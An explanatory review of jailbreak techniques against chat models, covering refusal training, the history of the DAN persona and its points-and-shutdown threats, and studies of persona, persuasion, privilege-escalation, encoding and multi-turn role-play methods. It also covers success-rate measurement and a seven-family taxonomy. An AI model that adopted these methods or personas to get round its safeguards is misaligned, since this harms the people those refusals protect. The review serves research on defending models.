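# Jailbreak techniques for language models: persona, role-play and other prompt-based methods, and how they compare

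## How chat models learn to refuse, and what counts as a jailbreak

Safety training teaches language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help building a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content this training taught it to refuse. Users have written jailbreaks since late 2022. Many of the best-known ones ask the model to play a character or continue a story, while others disguise the request, argue for it, or work up to it over a long conversation. Jailbreaks are ordinary text, so anyone who can type into a chat window can send one.

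Refusal gives way to this kind of pressure partly because of how models acquire it, which is late in training and mostly by example.

### From predicting text to declining requests

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They feed it a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. To write, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. This training does not distinguish helpful answers from dangerous ones. A model trained only this way might follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since web pages contain both.

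Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". To address it, they trained GPT-3 at OpenAI in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote example answers and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant generated answers to 31,000 prompts and an algorithm adjusted it to produce answers that the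 reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the output of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

InstructGPT followed instructions well, including harmful ones, which Ouyang and colleagues considered perhaps its greatest limitation. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They left refusal for later work. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training for helpfulness alone can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Developers therefore have to add refusal deliberately.

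The simplest way is to add examples of it to the fine-tuning data, pairing harmful prompts with polite refusals and mixing these pairs in with ordinary prompts and answers. Averaged over every prompt and answer in the mixture, training then minimises the loss

$$\ell(q, a) = -\log p(a_1 \mid q) - \log p(a_2 \mid q, a_1) - \dots - \log p(a_k \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the tokens of the target answer, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each of those tokens after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model gives the whole target answer a high probability. This is still next-token prediction. The only change is in the data, where a refusal is now the text that follows a harmful request. Not many such pairs are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and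 colleagues, puts the figure at around 5% of the data, which is often enough for safe answers to around 95% of toxic prompts. That is cheap, but it means that a small sample of harmful requests has to stand in for every way in which someone might later phrase one.

Feedback can also come from an AI. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised its own answer against a written principle and then rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and the researchers trained the reward model on those comparisons instead of human labels of harm. About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels usually needed. The researchers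 also wanted the new model to explain its refusals, because their earlier assistant had learned to be evasive, sometimes for the rest of a conversation, after crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers.

Safety training can cause false refusals, in which a model rejects a harmless question because it looks like a harmful one, so developers cannot simply make models refuse more. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse using example refusals, chains of reasoning that justify the decision, and preferences between answers. None of these three methods met all of their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability, and can be corrected with small edits.

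OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for its models, acknowledges that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Writing a jailbreak amounts to looking for a situation where this happens.

### What reaches the model

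A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on such lists to play a single participant, the assistant. Persona prompts ask the model to play somebody else. The user prompt is what the person types. The system prompt comes before it, usually from whoever built the application, and sets out the assistant's job and limits. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of instructions to act as a helpful and concise financial assistant. Users often never see the system prompt.

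OpenAI gives its fixed rules the highest authority, followed by its own system messages, the instructions of the developer who built the application, and then the user's instructions. Text that a user quotes, or that a tool such as a web browser returns, has no authority of its own. A user can ask for a pirate character who swears and get one, because the guideline against swearing is a default, but no user can override fixed rules such as those on weapons of mass destruction.

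In practice, a model receives text of every rank as one stream, and NIST traces many security problems to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, summarised by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), found that models cannot reliably tell privileged text from a user's. Models learn the order of authority just as they learn to refuse, and both can fail in the same way.

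In a single-turn test, the researcher sends one message and scores one answer. In a multi-turn conversation, the model receives the earlier exchanges along with each new message, so a user can rephrase a refused request or build up to a request over several messages.

The last distinction is between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and hosted models, which people can reach only through the provider's service. The provider of a hosted model can add filters, monitor use and act against accounts. A test of a hosted model is therefore often a test of both the model and these protections, and a refusal may come from either. The protections help, but according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. Someone running an open-weight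 model can leave the provider's protections out. Developers have begun to train open-weight models to resist tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled the safeguards.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaking and prompt injection "are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024), though people often use "prompt injection" for both. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its rules, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party uses text that the model reads to act against the user. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one email might contain a hidden instruction to forward private messages to a stranger.

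NIST distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection slightly differently than Willison does. It defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, intended to get around restrictions on what the model may output, and it calls the inbox case *indirect* prompt injection. In *direct* prompt injection, users add instructions to override the application's. Because NIST uses "prompt injection" for both, readers have to check which kind a given statistic covers. Indirect injection matters more as assistants gain access to email and browsers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the software-security foundation OWASP has ranked prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications for three years running.

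This report covers jailbreaks that use text prompts sent by someone who sees only the model's answers. Security researchers call this black-box access. The report leaves out gibberish strings optimised by computer search, changes to a model's weights, and attacks carried in images, because these exploit other kinds of access or input and have their own literatures.

### Counting successes

To measure a technique, a researcher takes a set of harmful requests, applies the technique to each, sends them to a target model and counts how many harmful answers come back. The attack success rate, or ASR, is

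$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{requests that drew a harmful answer}}{\text{requests sent}}$$

Whatever decides which answers are harmful is usually called the judge, and it can be a person, a rule or another model. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts an answer without them as a success. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) instead uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to decide which answers to 420 harmful prompts were refusals, because phrase-matching misses some refusals, and how many it misses depends on the style of the model being tested. Any such error makes the reported rate less accurate.

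An answer that isn't a refusal can also be harmless, for example because it is garbled or off topic. A low refusal rate (the share of requests the model declines) therefore doesn't prove a high attack success rate (ASR).

The other number a reader needs is the baseline. Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests. As direct requests, asked plainly with no technique, 10 of them draw harmful answers. With the technique, 30 do. The ASR is 30%, the direct-request ASR is 10%, and the technique has added 20 percentage points. A paper that printed only the 30% would be crediting the technique with harmful answers that the model gives to anyone who asks. Now take a second model, which answers 28 of the same requests when asked directly and 30 with the technique. The headline figure is again 30%, but here the technique has done next to nothing. On a third model that refuses every direct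 request, the technique would account for all 30. Without the baseline these three results look identical. (Even the 20 points are a net figure, since a technique can also spoil some requests that would have succeeded plainly.)

Direct requests are worth testing on their own. For *Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with single questions about terrorist misuse, using no follow-up and no jailbreak. The testers worded each question in three ways: with a stated intent to do harm, with no stated purpose, and with a harmless purpose such as research. They treat their results as lower bounds, because a real user would try again after a refusal. The third wording is close to a jailbreak technique, so it takes some care to define a direct request.

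In *SoK*, a review of 272 studies, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that an attack success rate (ASR) is a property of the whole set-up rather than of the technique. The set-up includes the target model, the technique, any defence in place, the sample of requests and the judge, so the same technique can have a different ASR when any of the others changes.

### Why researchers publish jailbreaks

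One reason to collect jailbreaks is to fix the weaknesses they expose. Anthropic used the prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke its early models as material for training later ones. Ouyang and colleagues had already proposed having contractors look for a model's worst behaviour and adding what they found to the training data.

Defences also look stronger than they are until somebody attacks them seriously. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and participants in a 500-person competition defeated them all. One defence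 stopped every fixed test prompt but failed against 99% of the automated attacks.

Jailbreak research is risky to publish because it is dual-use. A prompt that helps a developer find a weakness can also help an attacker exploit it. In *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe online communities that share and refine prompts and work around new defences, and argue that this sharing has considerably increased the threat. Researchers also add to the supply. Hong and colleagues publicly released 445,752 jailbreak prompts so that other teams could run comparable tests. However, much of this material was already circulating, and the provider of a hosted model can respond once a prompt is public. This defence of publishing is weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Publishing success rates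 and explanations of why a technique works seems easy to defend. Publishing working prompts in bulk is harder to defend, although other researchers need them to rerun the tests.

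## Persona and role-play prompts, from the first hand-written characters to controlled tests

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of that day, users had found several ways around its refusals, and the blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected them. Another post, *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, retested a batch of these methods almost a week after the release. One of the simplest, telling the model to switch to an unsafe mode, had worked on 4 December, but by the time the post went up, ChatGPT replied that it had only its default mode. OpenAI had therefore probably begun patching within days, though the fix was only partial.

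### "Do Anything Now"

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is the best-known jailbreak character and appeared on Reddit later that month. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), its inventor was a 22-year-old college student identified only as Walker. He had seen other Reddit users get ChatGPT to act as a computer terminal, or to discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in the voice of a teenage "mean girl". His prompt asked ChatGPT to play an AI that had escaped its rules. In that role, ChatGPT said the CIA killed President Kennedy and offered thoughts on Hitler. Walker said he wanted to show that the restrictions weren't as strict as they looked.

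Within days, some users found that DAN had started refusing too. They reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Eventually asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, and in February 2023 a Reddit user posted DAN 5.0, which added a game in which the character lost points for refusing and would "cease to exist" at zero. Users cannot switch the model off, but many reported that the threat worked. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the model was only producing a plausible continuation, and that a plausible response to a death threat is to act afraid and comply.

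DAN never worked reliably. Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT* reported users' complaints that ChatGPT would sometimes "snap awake" and refuse if they made things too obvious. When journalists tried the prompt for Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, ChatGPT took the role but declined their requests "even as DAN".

OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, although its chief technology officer had said in December that it was updating ChatGPT's model weekly. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reported a slightly fuller response in April. A spokesperson said the company encouraged people to test its models' limits and learned from what they did, but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its policies. The company's president said it was considering paying people to report weaknesses. The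 article also described Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. One of the site's role-plays, which cast the model as an evil confidant, worked only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reconstructed the site's votes from 188 archived copies of its pages and found 76 distinct jailbreaks that first appeared during 2023, with different ones most popular at different times. Jailbreaking also became an ordinary topic of conversation among ChatGPT users. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) sorted 137,154 Reddit posts by topic, and discussions of jailbreaking and content policy formed a category of their own.

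Early retests support the users' impression of an arms race, although the fixes reached some models sooner than others. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) took the persona prompt with the most votes in a large online collection and tried it on the March and June 2023 versions of two models. GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31%, while GPT-3.5's only fell from 100% to 96%. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of DAN, and the newest got past the restrictions in all 200 attempts. Older versions did worse, and the paper's explanation is that OpenAI had learned to block them. If so, the later prompts did better because OpenAI had not yet blocked them, rather than because they were better designed.

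### A year of shared prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of this first year. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over eight months. Most of the jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord until August 2023, and from websites after that. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection, and one group of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

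The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording. Eleven groups contained nine or more prompts. The earliest and most widespread group contained DAN and its close variants, which stopped spreading after October 2023. Prompts in other groups stated that a developer mode was on, that the conversation took place inside a fictional machine, or that it was an exception to the usual ethical rules. Most jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts for games and stories, many of which also ask ChatGPT to play a character. A filter based on meaning would therefore have trouble blocking the jailbreaks without also blocking the harmless prompts.

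Shen and colleagues tested how well the prompts worked on six models. They combined five prompts from each of the 11 large groups with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked every question five times with each prompt, which makes 107,250 samples. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question. For example, if the question was how to build a botnet, explaining what a botnet is did not count.

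| Target model | Direct-request ASR | Average ASR with a jailbreak | ASR with the most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The direct-request rates are high partly because the 13 topics include legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which most of the models usually answered without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks had more effect on topics where a model had resisted direct requests. On GPT-3.5 they raised the ASR for illegal activity from 5.3% to 51.7%, and for fraud from 0.7% to 63.2%. For political lobbying they lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6%. In one case, the prompt had given the model a character with a solely sexual purpose, and the model declined to write campaign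 emails because the task was outside that role.

Losses of this kind explain most of PaLM 2's surprisingly small average gain. Jailbreaks seem to have raised its overall ASR by less than three percentage points, but this average hides large changes in opposite directions. Its ASR rose from 12.7% to 49.3% for illegal activity and fell from 91.3% to 66.2% for legal opinions. Dolly's gain was small because the model already refused so little that jailbreaks had little room to raise its ASR.

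Five of the prompts reached an ASR above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. That figure measures only how long the text stayed up. A better guide to how long the prompts kept working is the test that Shen and colleagues ran on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average ASR was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version.

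Direct requests succeeded about 41% of the time on all three versions, so by November GPT-3.5 was much less likely to answer a request with a typical jailbreak added than the same request alone. With some of these prompts attached, it even refused to add 1 and 1. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. If so, the safeguard was easy to evade, since small changes of wording raised the best prompt's ASR from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

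*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) found a much gentler decline for hand-written jailbreaks on the same three versions, from 77.2% to 66.1% to 51.3%. In both papers the old prompts became less effective, but the November rate in this one is five times the rate in the other. Hong and colleagues' point about set-ups would lead us to expect this gap, and neither figure can be taken as the general rate at which old jailbreaks still worked.

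### What a persona prompt contains

A typical DAN prompt combines several techniques, which makes it a poor test of any one of them. It assigns the model an identity other than the default assistant. It creates fictional distance by presenting the exchange as a game or a story, where the answer belongs to a character. It claims permission, for instance by stating that the character has no rules. It also pressures the model to stay in character with reminders, points or threats.

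The groups of prompts that Shen and colleagues found rely on different elements. Developer mode uses mostly a claim of permission, while the fictional machine uses distance. But the researchers tested whole prompts, most of which mix several elements, so a difference between two groups can't be attributed to any one element.

Researchers have isolated identity better than the other elements. They have also tested fictional distance separately, including with stories nested inside stories on newer models. The evidence on claimed permission is little more than the informal retests of December 2022, in which users asked for a different mode without inventing a character. The evidence on pressure is weaker still. It consists mainly of users' reports that DAN 5.0 worked where earlier versions had stopped working, but DAN 5.0 was also newer, so OpenAI had had less time to block it.

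### Testing the identity on its own

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, March 2023) tested GPT-3.5 with 90 personas: 69 historical figures, 12 common names, and nine bare descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person". A system prompt told the model to speak in the style of the given person, but did not suggest that any rule had been lifted. The researchers asked each persona to say something, usually something bad, about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions and professions. They also had the personas complete 2,000 unfinished sentences, for over half a million outputs in all.

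They measured the probability that the model would respond rather than decline. Separately, they measured the toxicity of its answers, which an automatic tool for detecting hurtful language scored from 0 to 1. For each persona and subject, they generated five answers and kept the highest score.

With no persona, the model responded 13% of the time, with a toxicity of 0.11. As "a bad person" it responded 96% of the time, with a toxicity of 0.62, and as dictators 86% of the time, with a toxicity of 0.40. These increases are not very surprising, since the model was asked to say something nasty while playing a nasty character.

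When playing a milder character, "a normal person", the model responded 38% of the time, almost three times as often as with no persona, but its toxicity rose only to 0.14. When playing businesspeople, it responded 52% of the time, with a toxicity of 0.15. Almost any persona seems to have made the model more likely to respond, but how offensive it became depended heavily on the character.

The effect was also smaller when the prompt did not ask for an insult. On the unfinished sentences, the historical figures scored between 0.11 and 0.16 on average, depending on their category, against 0.09 for the model with no persona. Toxicity is also a narrow kind of harm, and a model that insults a country in the voice of a dictator may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

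Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, covered a much wider range of harms and matched the character to the request, for example an aggressive propagandist for disinformation. They used one request for each of 43 categories of content that providers prohibit. An AI assistant wrote 15 persona prompts per request, and the researchers collected three answers to each prompt, or 1,935 per target model. For comparison, they collected 20 answers per request without a persona, or 860 per model. GPT-4 judged the answers.

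| Target model | Harmful answers without a persona | Harmful answers with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.5% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.9% |

The paper's headline result is that GPT-4 gave harmful answers 185 times as often with personas. That ratio is unreliable because the rate without personas, 0.23% of 860 answers, amounts to two answers, and two more would have halved the ratio. The difference of 42 percentage points is much more reliable, though it may be too low. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, they found that the judge had missed about a third of the harmful ones, while 91% of those it flagged were harmful.

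It is less clear that the personas were overcoming refusals. Shah and colleagues describe their requests as ones a model would decline by default, but several of those they print are innocuous on their own. One is a request for ways someone might spread their perspective widely. A model can answer that with harmless advice as an ordinary assistant, but will produce propaganda when playing a propagandist. The harmful intent then comes from the persona, and there may be no refusal to overcome. The highest rates fit this reading. They were for promoting xenophobia (96%), disinformation campaigns (83%) and sexism (81%), where the harm lies largely in the opinions a character expresses.

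The ranking of the three models also needs care because they did not all receive the persona in the same place. Claude 2 did not accept system prompts at the time, so its persona went in the user's message, while GPT-4 and Vicuna received theirs in the system prompt, which carries more authority. Claude 2 still produced harmful answers most often.

### Fewer refusals without more harm

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, found that a persona can stop a model from refusing and still get almost no harmful answers out of it. Their personas described a personality and didn't mention the particular request. For each of two target models, they took the persona that had produced the fewest refusals in earlier trials and tested it on 520 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection.

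A classifier checked every answer for a refusal, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer provided harmful content and rated its harmfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers then repeated the test with a persuasion method, which argues for the request, alone and combined with the persona.

| Target model and technique | Refusal rate | ASR | Average harmfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct request | 98.7% | 4.8% | 1.10 |
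| GPT-4o-mini, persona | 1.3% | 5.0% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persuasion | 59.8% | 48.1% | 3.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persona and persuasion | 0.8% | 68.1% | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o, direct request | 99.2% | 3.7% | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o, persona | 0.8% | 4.4% | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o, persuasion | 57.7% | 54.6% | 3.30 |
| GPT-4o, persona and persuasion | 0.8% | 71.2% | 3.14 |

On GPT-4o-mini, the persona removed nearly every refusal, but the attack success rate (ASR) changed by only 0.2 percentage points. More than 90% of answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a model would sometimes deflect the request instead of refusing or complying. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given this persona an ASR of almost 99%.

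A refusal also doesn't always mean that the attack failed. For direct requests to GPT-4o-mini, the refusal rate and the ASR add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have counted as both refusals and successful attacks. The researchers saw examples in which the model opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful information anyway.

A persona can therefore stop a model from refusing without making it provide the harmful content. Adding the persona to persuasion still raised the ASR by 20 points on GPT-4o-mini and by almost 17 on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona weakens the model's tendency to refuse, which makes it easier to draw out the content with the other technique.

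That is plausible, but two results don't fit it well. First, when they tried the GPT-4o-mini persona alone on Llama-3.1-8B, it only reduced refusals from 99.6% to 87.5%, yet adding it to persuasion raised the ASR from 49.3% to 80.5%, the largest gain on any of the five models tested. The number of refusals a persona removes by itself is evidently a poor guide to how much it will add to another technique. Second, adding the persona to persuasion hardly changed the harmfulness rating on GPT-4o-mini and slightly lowered it on GPT-4o. Many of the additional successes may have been borderline cases that only just met the judge's threshold.

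Personas can still produce harm by themselves. Zhang and colleagues had picked the earlier persona for low refusal. When they picked one for high ASR instead and tested it on GPT-4o-mini with TrustLLM, a broader set of requests, its ASR was 45.1%, compared with 22.5% for direct requests. The model refused more often with this persona (23.7%) than with the one chosen for low refusal (3.4%), but this persona still produced more harm. Adding persuasion did not raise its ASR. The combination reached 43.7%, about the same as persuasion alone.

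### Characters that change over a long conversation

All of these experiments scored single answers, but people who use role-play for entertainment may stay in a scene for hours. Several papers examine what happens to the character over that time. Some of them use the word "jailbreak" for a change unrelated to harmful content.

In *RoleBreak*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "jailbreak" to mean getting a model to answer out of character. If a model playing Beethoven gives a competent account of plate tectonics, the attack has succeeded. They wrote 1,013 questions for 50 characters and found out-of-character answers 41% of the time for Claude 3 Haiku, 48% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for Mistral-7B. Their examples are single questions rather than long scenes. The usual relationship between jailbreaks and refusal is also reversed, since the correct response is often for Beethoven to say he has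 never heard of the subject.

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, study the effect of conversation history. In their scenario, a company has given its assistant a stable personality, such as an agreeable tutor, and a user tries to turn it into the opposite. They gave eight models personality questionnaires before and after the attempt and measured the change as a percentage of the largest possible shift. On one questionnaire, their method shifted GPT-4o by 90% and DeepSeek-V3 by 96%, and its effect grew with the number of turns. For comparison, they tested a DAN-style prompt, which shifted GPT-4o by 0% and DeepSeek-V3 by 92%.

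These large effects are changes in personality scores. A disagreeable tutor is a problem for the company that deployed it, and possibly for the student, but the questionnaires do not test whether the tutor would now help with a harmful request.

Some evidence on harmful content comes from companion apps, which are built to play characters. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) sent nine simulated users through 25 scenarios on Character.ai and classed 35.7% of the app's responses as harmful. Harm was most frequent when the app supported and mirrored users who expressed risky intentions or harmful beliefs. But the "personas" in the title are those of the simulated users, and the study tested how the app treats people in a bad state, not whether a character can be used to get around a refusal.

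*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to the question. The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At ten points along the way, they inserted test questions, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful, and recorded how often the models refused.

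At the start of a conversation, the characters were more likely than the default assistant to comply with a harmful request, and also more likely to refuse a harmless one. As the conversation went on, they refused harmful requests more often, until their refusal rate was close to the default assistant's. Their style and knowledge also drifted toward the default assistant's, and did so faster when the user asked for help with everyday tasks than when the user interviewed the character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured refusals, so the caution about Zhang and colleagues' personas also applies to these characters.

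DAN's users complained of a similar drift in early 2023, when ChatGPT kept returning to its normal behavior. They responded by adding reminders and threats. The conversations in this experiment were interviews and everyday tasks, so they don't show whether that kind of pressure can keep a model in character for longer.

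## How the techniques came to be sorted into families

Most of the jailbreaks shared in early 2023 involved asking the model to pretend, which made them hard to sort. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, the paper that compared successive versions of DAN, was an early attempt to sort them. The researchers took 78 prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website. Three researchers independently labelled every prompt, starting from eight patterns in an online guide to prompting. They then compared their labels, revised the patterns and relabelled the prompts until they agreed on ten patterns, which they grouped into three types.

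Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the same question, for example by turning the exchange into a game. Attention shifting also changes the task, so that the model produces the forbidden answer as a by-product of translating a text or continuing a story. In privilege escalation, the user tells the model that its restrictions don't apply, for instance because it is in a developer mode.

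Pretending appeared in 97.4% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 18.0% and attention shifting in 6.4%. The total exceeds 100% because a prompt could belong to several types. More than three quarters of the prompts used pretending alone, and only two did not use it. According to the researchers, this is because pretending only requires setting a different scene, whereas the other types take some knowledge of programming or a second language. But all 78 prompts came from one website, so the percentages may partly reflect its visitors' preferences.

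A type that contains nearly all the prompts is also hard to compare with the others. Judging by the paper's test counts, 70 of the 78 prompts gave ChatGPT a character to play. On GPT-3.5 those prompts succeeded 87.4% of the time, and the rate for all 78 works out at 87.2%. The highest success rate (93.5%, for telling the model that it has been jailbroken) and the lowest (69.0%, for asking it to run a program) are each based on two prompts.

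Later researchers grouped the techniques differently. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) gathered prompts from more places, including Reddit, Discord and GitHub, and used "role play" for imaginary scenarios as well as characters. It also had a separate category for prompts that combine several strategies. By October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) had 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels to compare with their own classification of prompt injections in *SoK: PIAtlas*. Some of these sort attacks by what the attacker can see of the model, and others by the damage done or how the text reaches the model.

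### Seven families and a classroom test

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) merged many of the earlier schemes into seven families, based on how a prompt gets past the model's safeguards.

Impersonation and fiction covers characters, stories and games, along with requests presented as research. Privilege escalation claims a special mode or status in which the rules are off. Persuasion uses arguments and pressure that work on people, such as appeals to authority, emotion or urgency. Cognitive overload buries the request in a long or complicated task, or breaks it into pieces. Encoding changes how the request is written, through misspellings, ciphers or less common languages, so that it no longer resembles the examples in safety training. Conflicting goals gives the model an instruction that it cannot follow while also refusing. Data poisoning fills the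 conversation with false premises, examples of compliance or steadily more harmful steps. (The name is confusing, because "data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data, and here nobody trains anything.)

The encoding and conflicting-goals families correspond to the two causes of jailbreaks that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023. The other families come from a mixture of earlier lists, and some techniques moved to a different family. Prompts that urge the model to take responsibility for its own answers counted as pretending in 2023, but Giarrusso and colleagues put them under conflicting goals. This is a large change, since 62 of the 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat were labelled as urging responsibility in this way. Asking for a story moved from attention shifting to the family that also includes playing a character.

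To see how people use these techniques, the researchers ran a red-teaming challenge, in which participants attack a system to find its weaknesses. Forty-eight students on a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model developed at the university. They worked mostly in Italian, on nine tasks that ranged from eliciting gender bias or dangerous instructions to making the model reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded, and the researchers labelled each one by hand with the techniques it contained.

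| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Impersonation and fiction was by far the most common family in the students' conversations, appearing in 51% of them, but it was not clearly the most successful. Most of the differences in success between families are small enough to be chance. The families also overlap, because a conversation that used both a character and a conflicting goal counts in both. The seven families therefore total 311 successes, although only 185 conversations succeeded. Giarrusso and colleagues classed DAN, for example, as fiction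 combined with conflicting goals, and it succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations.

I would not read the table as a ranking of techniques for another reason too.

The tasks differed in difficulty, and the students did not try every technique on every task. One task, getting around an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt, had a success rate of 48%, which would raise the apparent success rate of any technique that students happened to use on it. Just over half of the successes (94 of 185) came from tasks that targeted the system prompt, and those tasks are closer to direct prompt injection than to jailbreaks.

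The researchers also tested whether the classification helps with detection. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of the other 91 successful conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% of the attempts without the list of families and 78.0% with it. Every conversation was a jailbreak, so the test didn't measure whether the list would also cause more false alarms. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. On average, it identified 22% of the families that the researchers had assigned by hand without the list, and 26% with it.

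### How a prompt is found and how it is packaged

A role-play that a person writes once may look identical to one that a program rewrites after every refusal, but the program has had many more tries. Sorting prompts into the seven families doesn't capture this difference. Giarrusso and colleagues put automated methods in a separate category.

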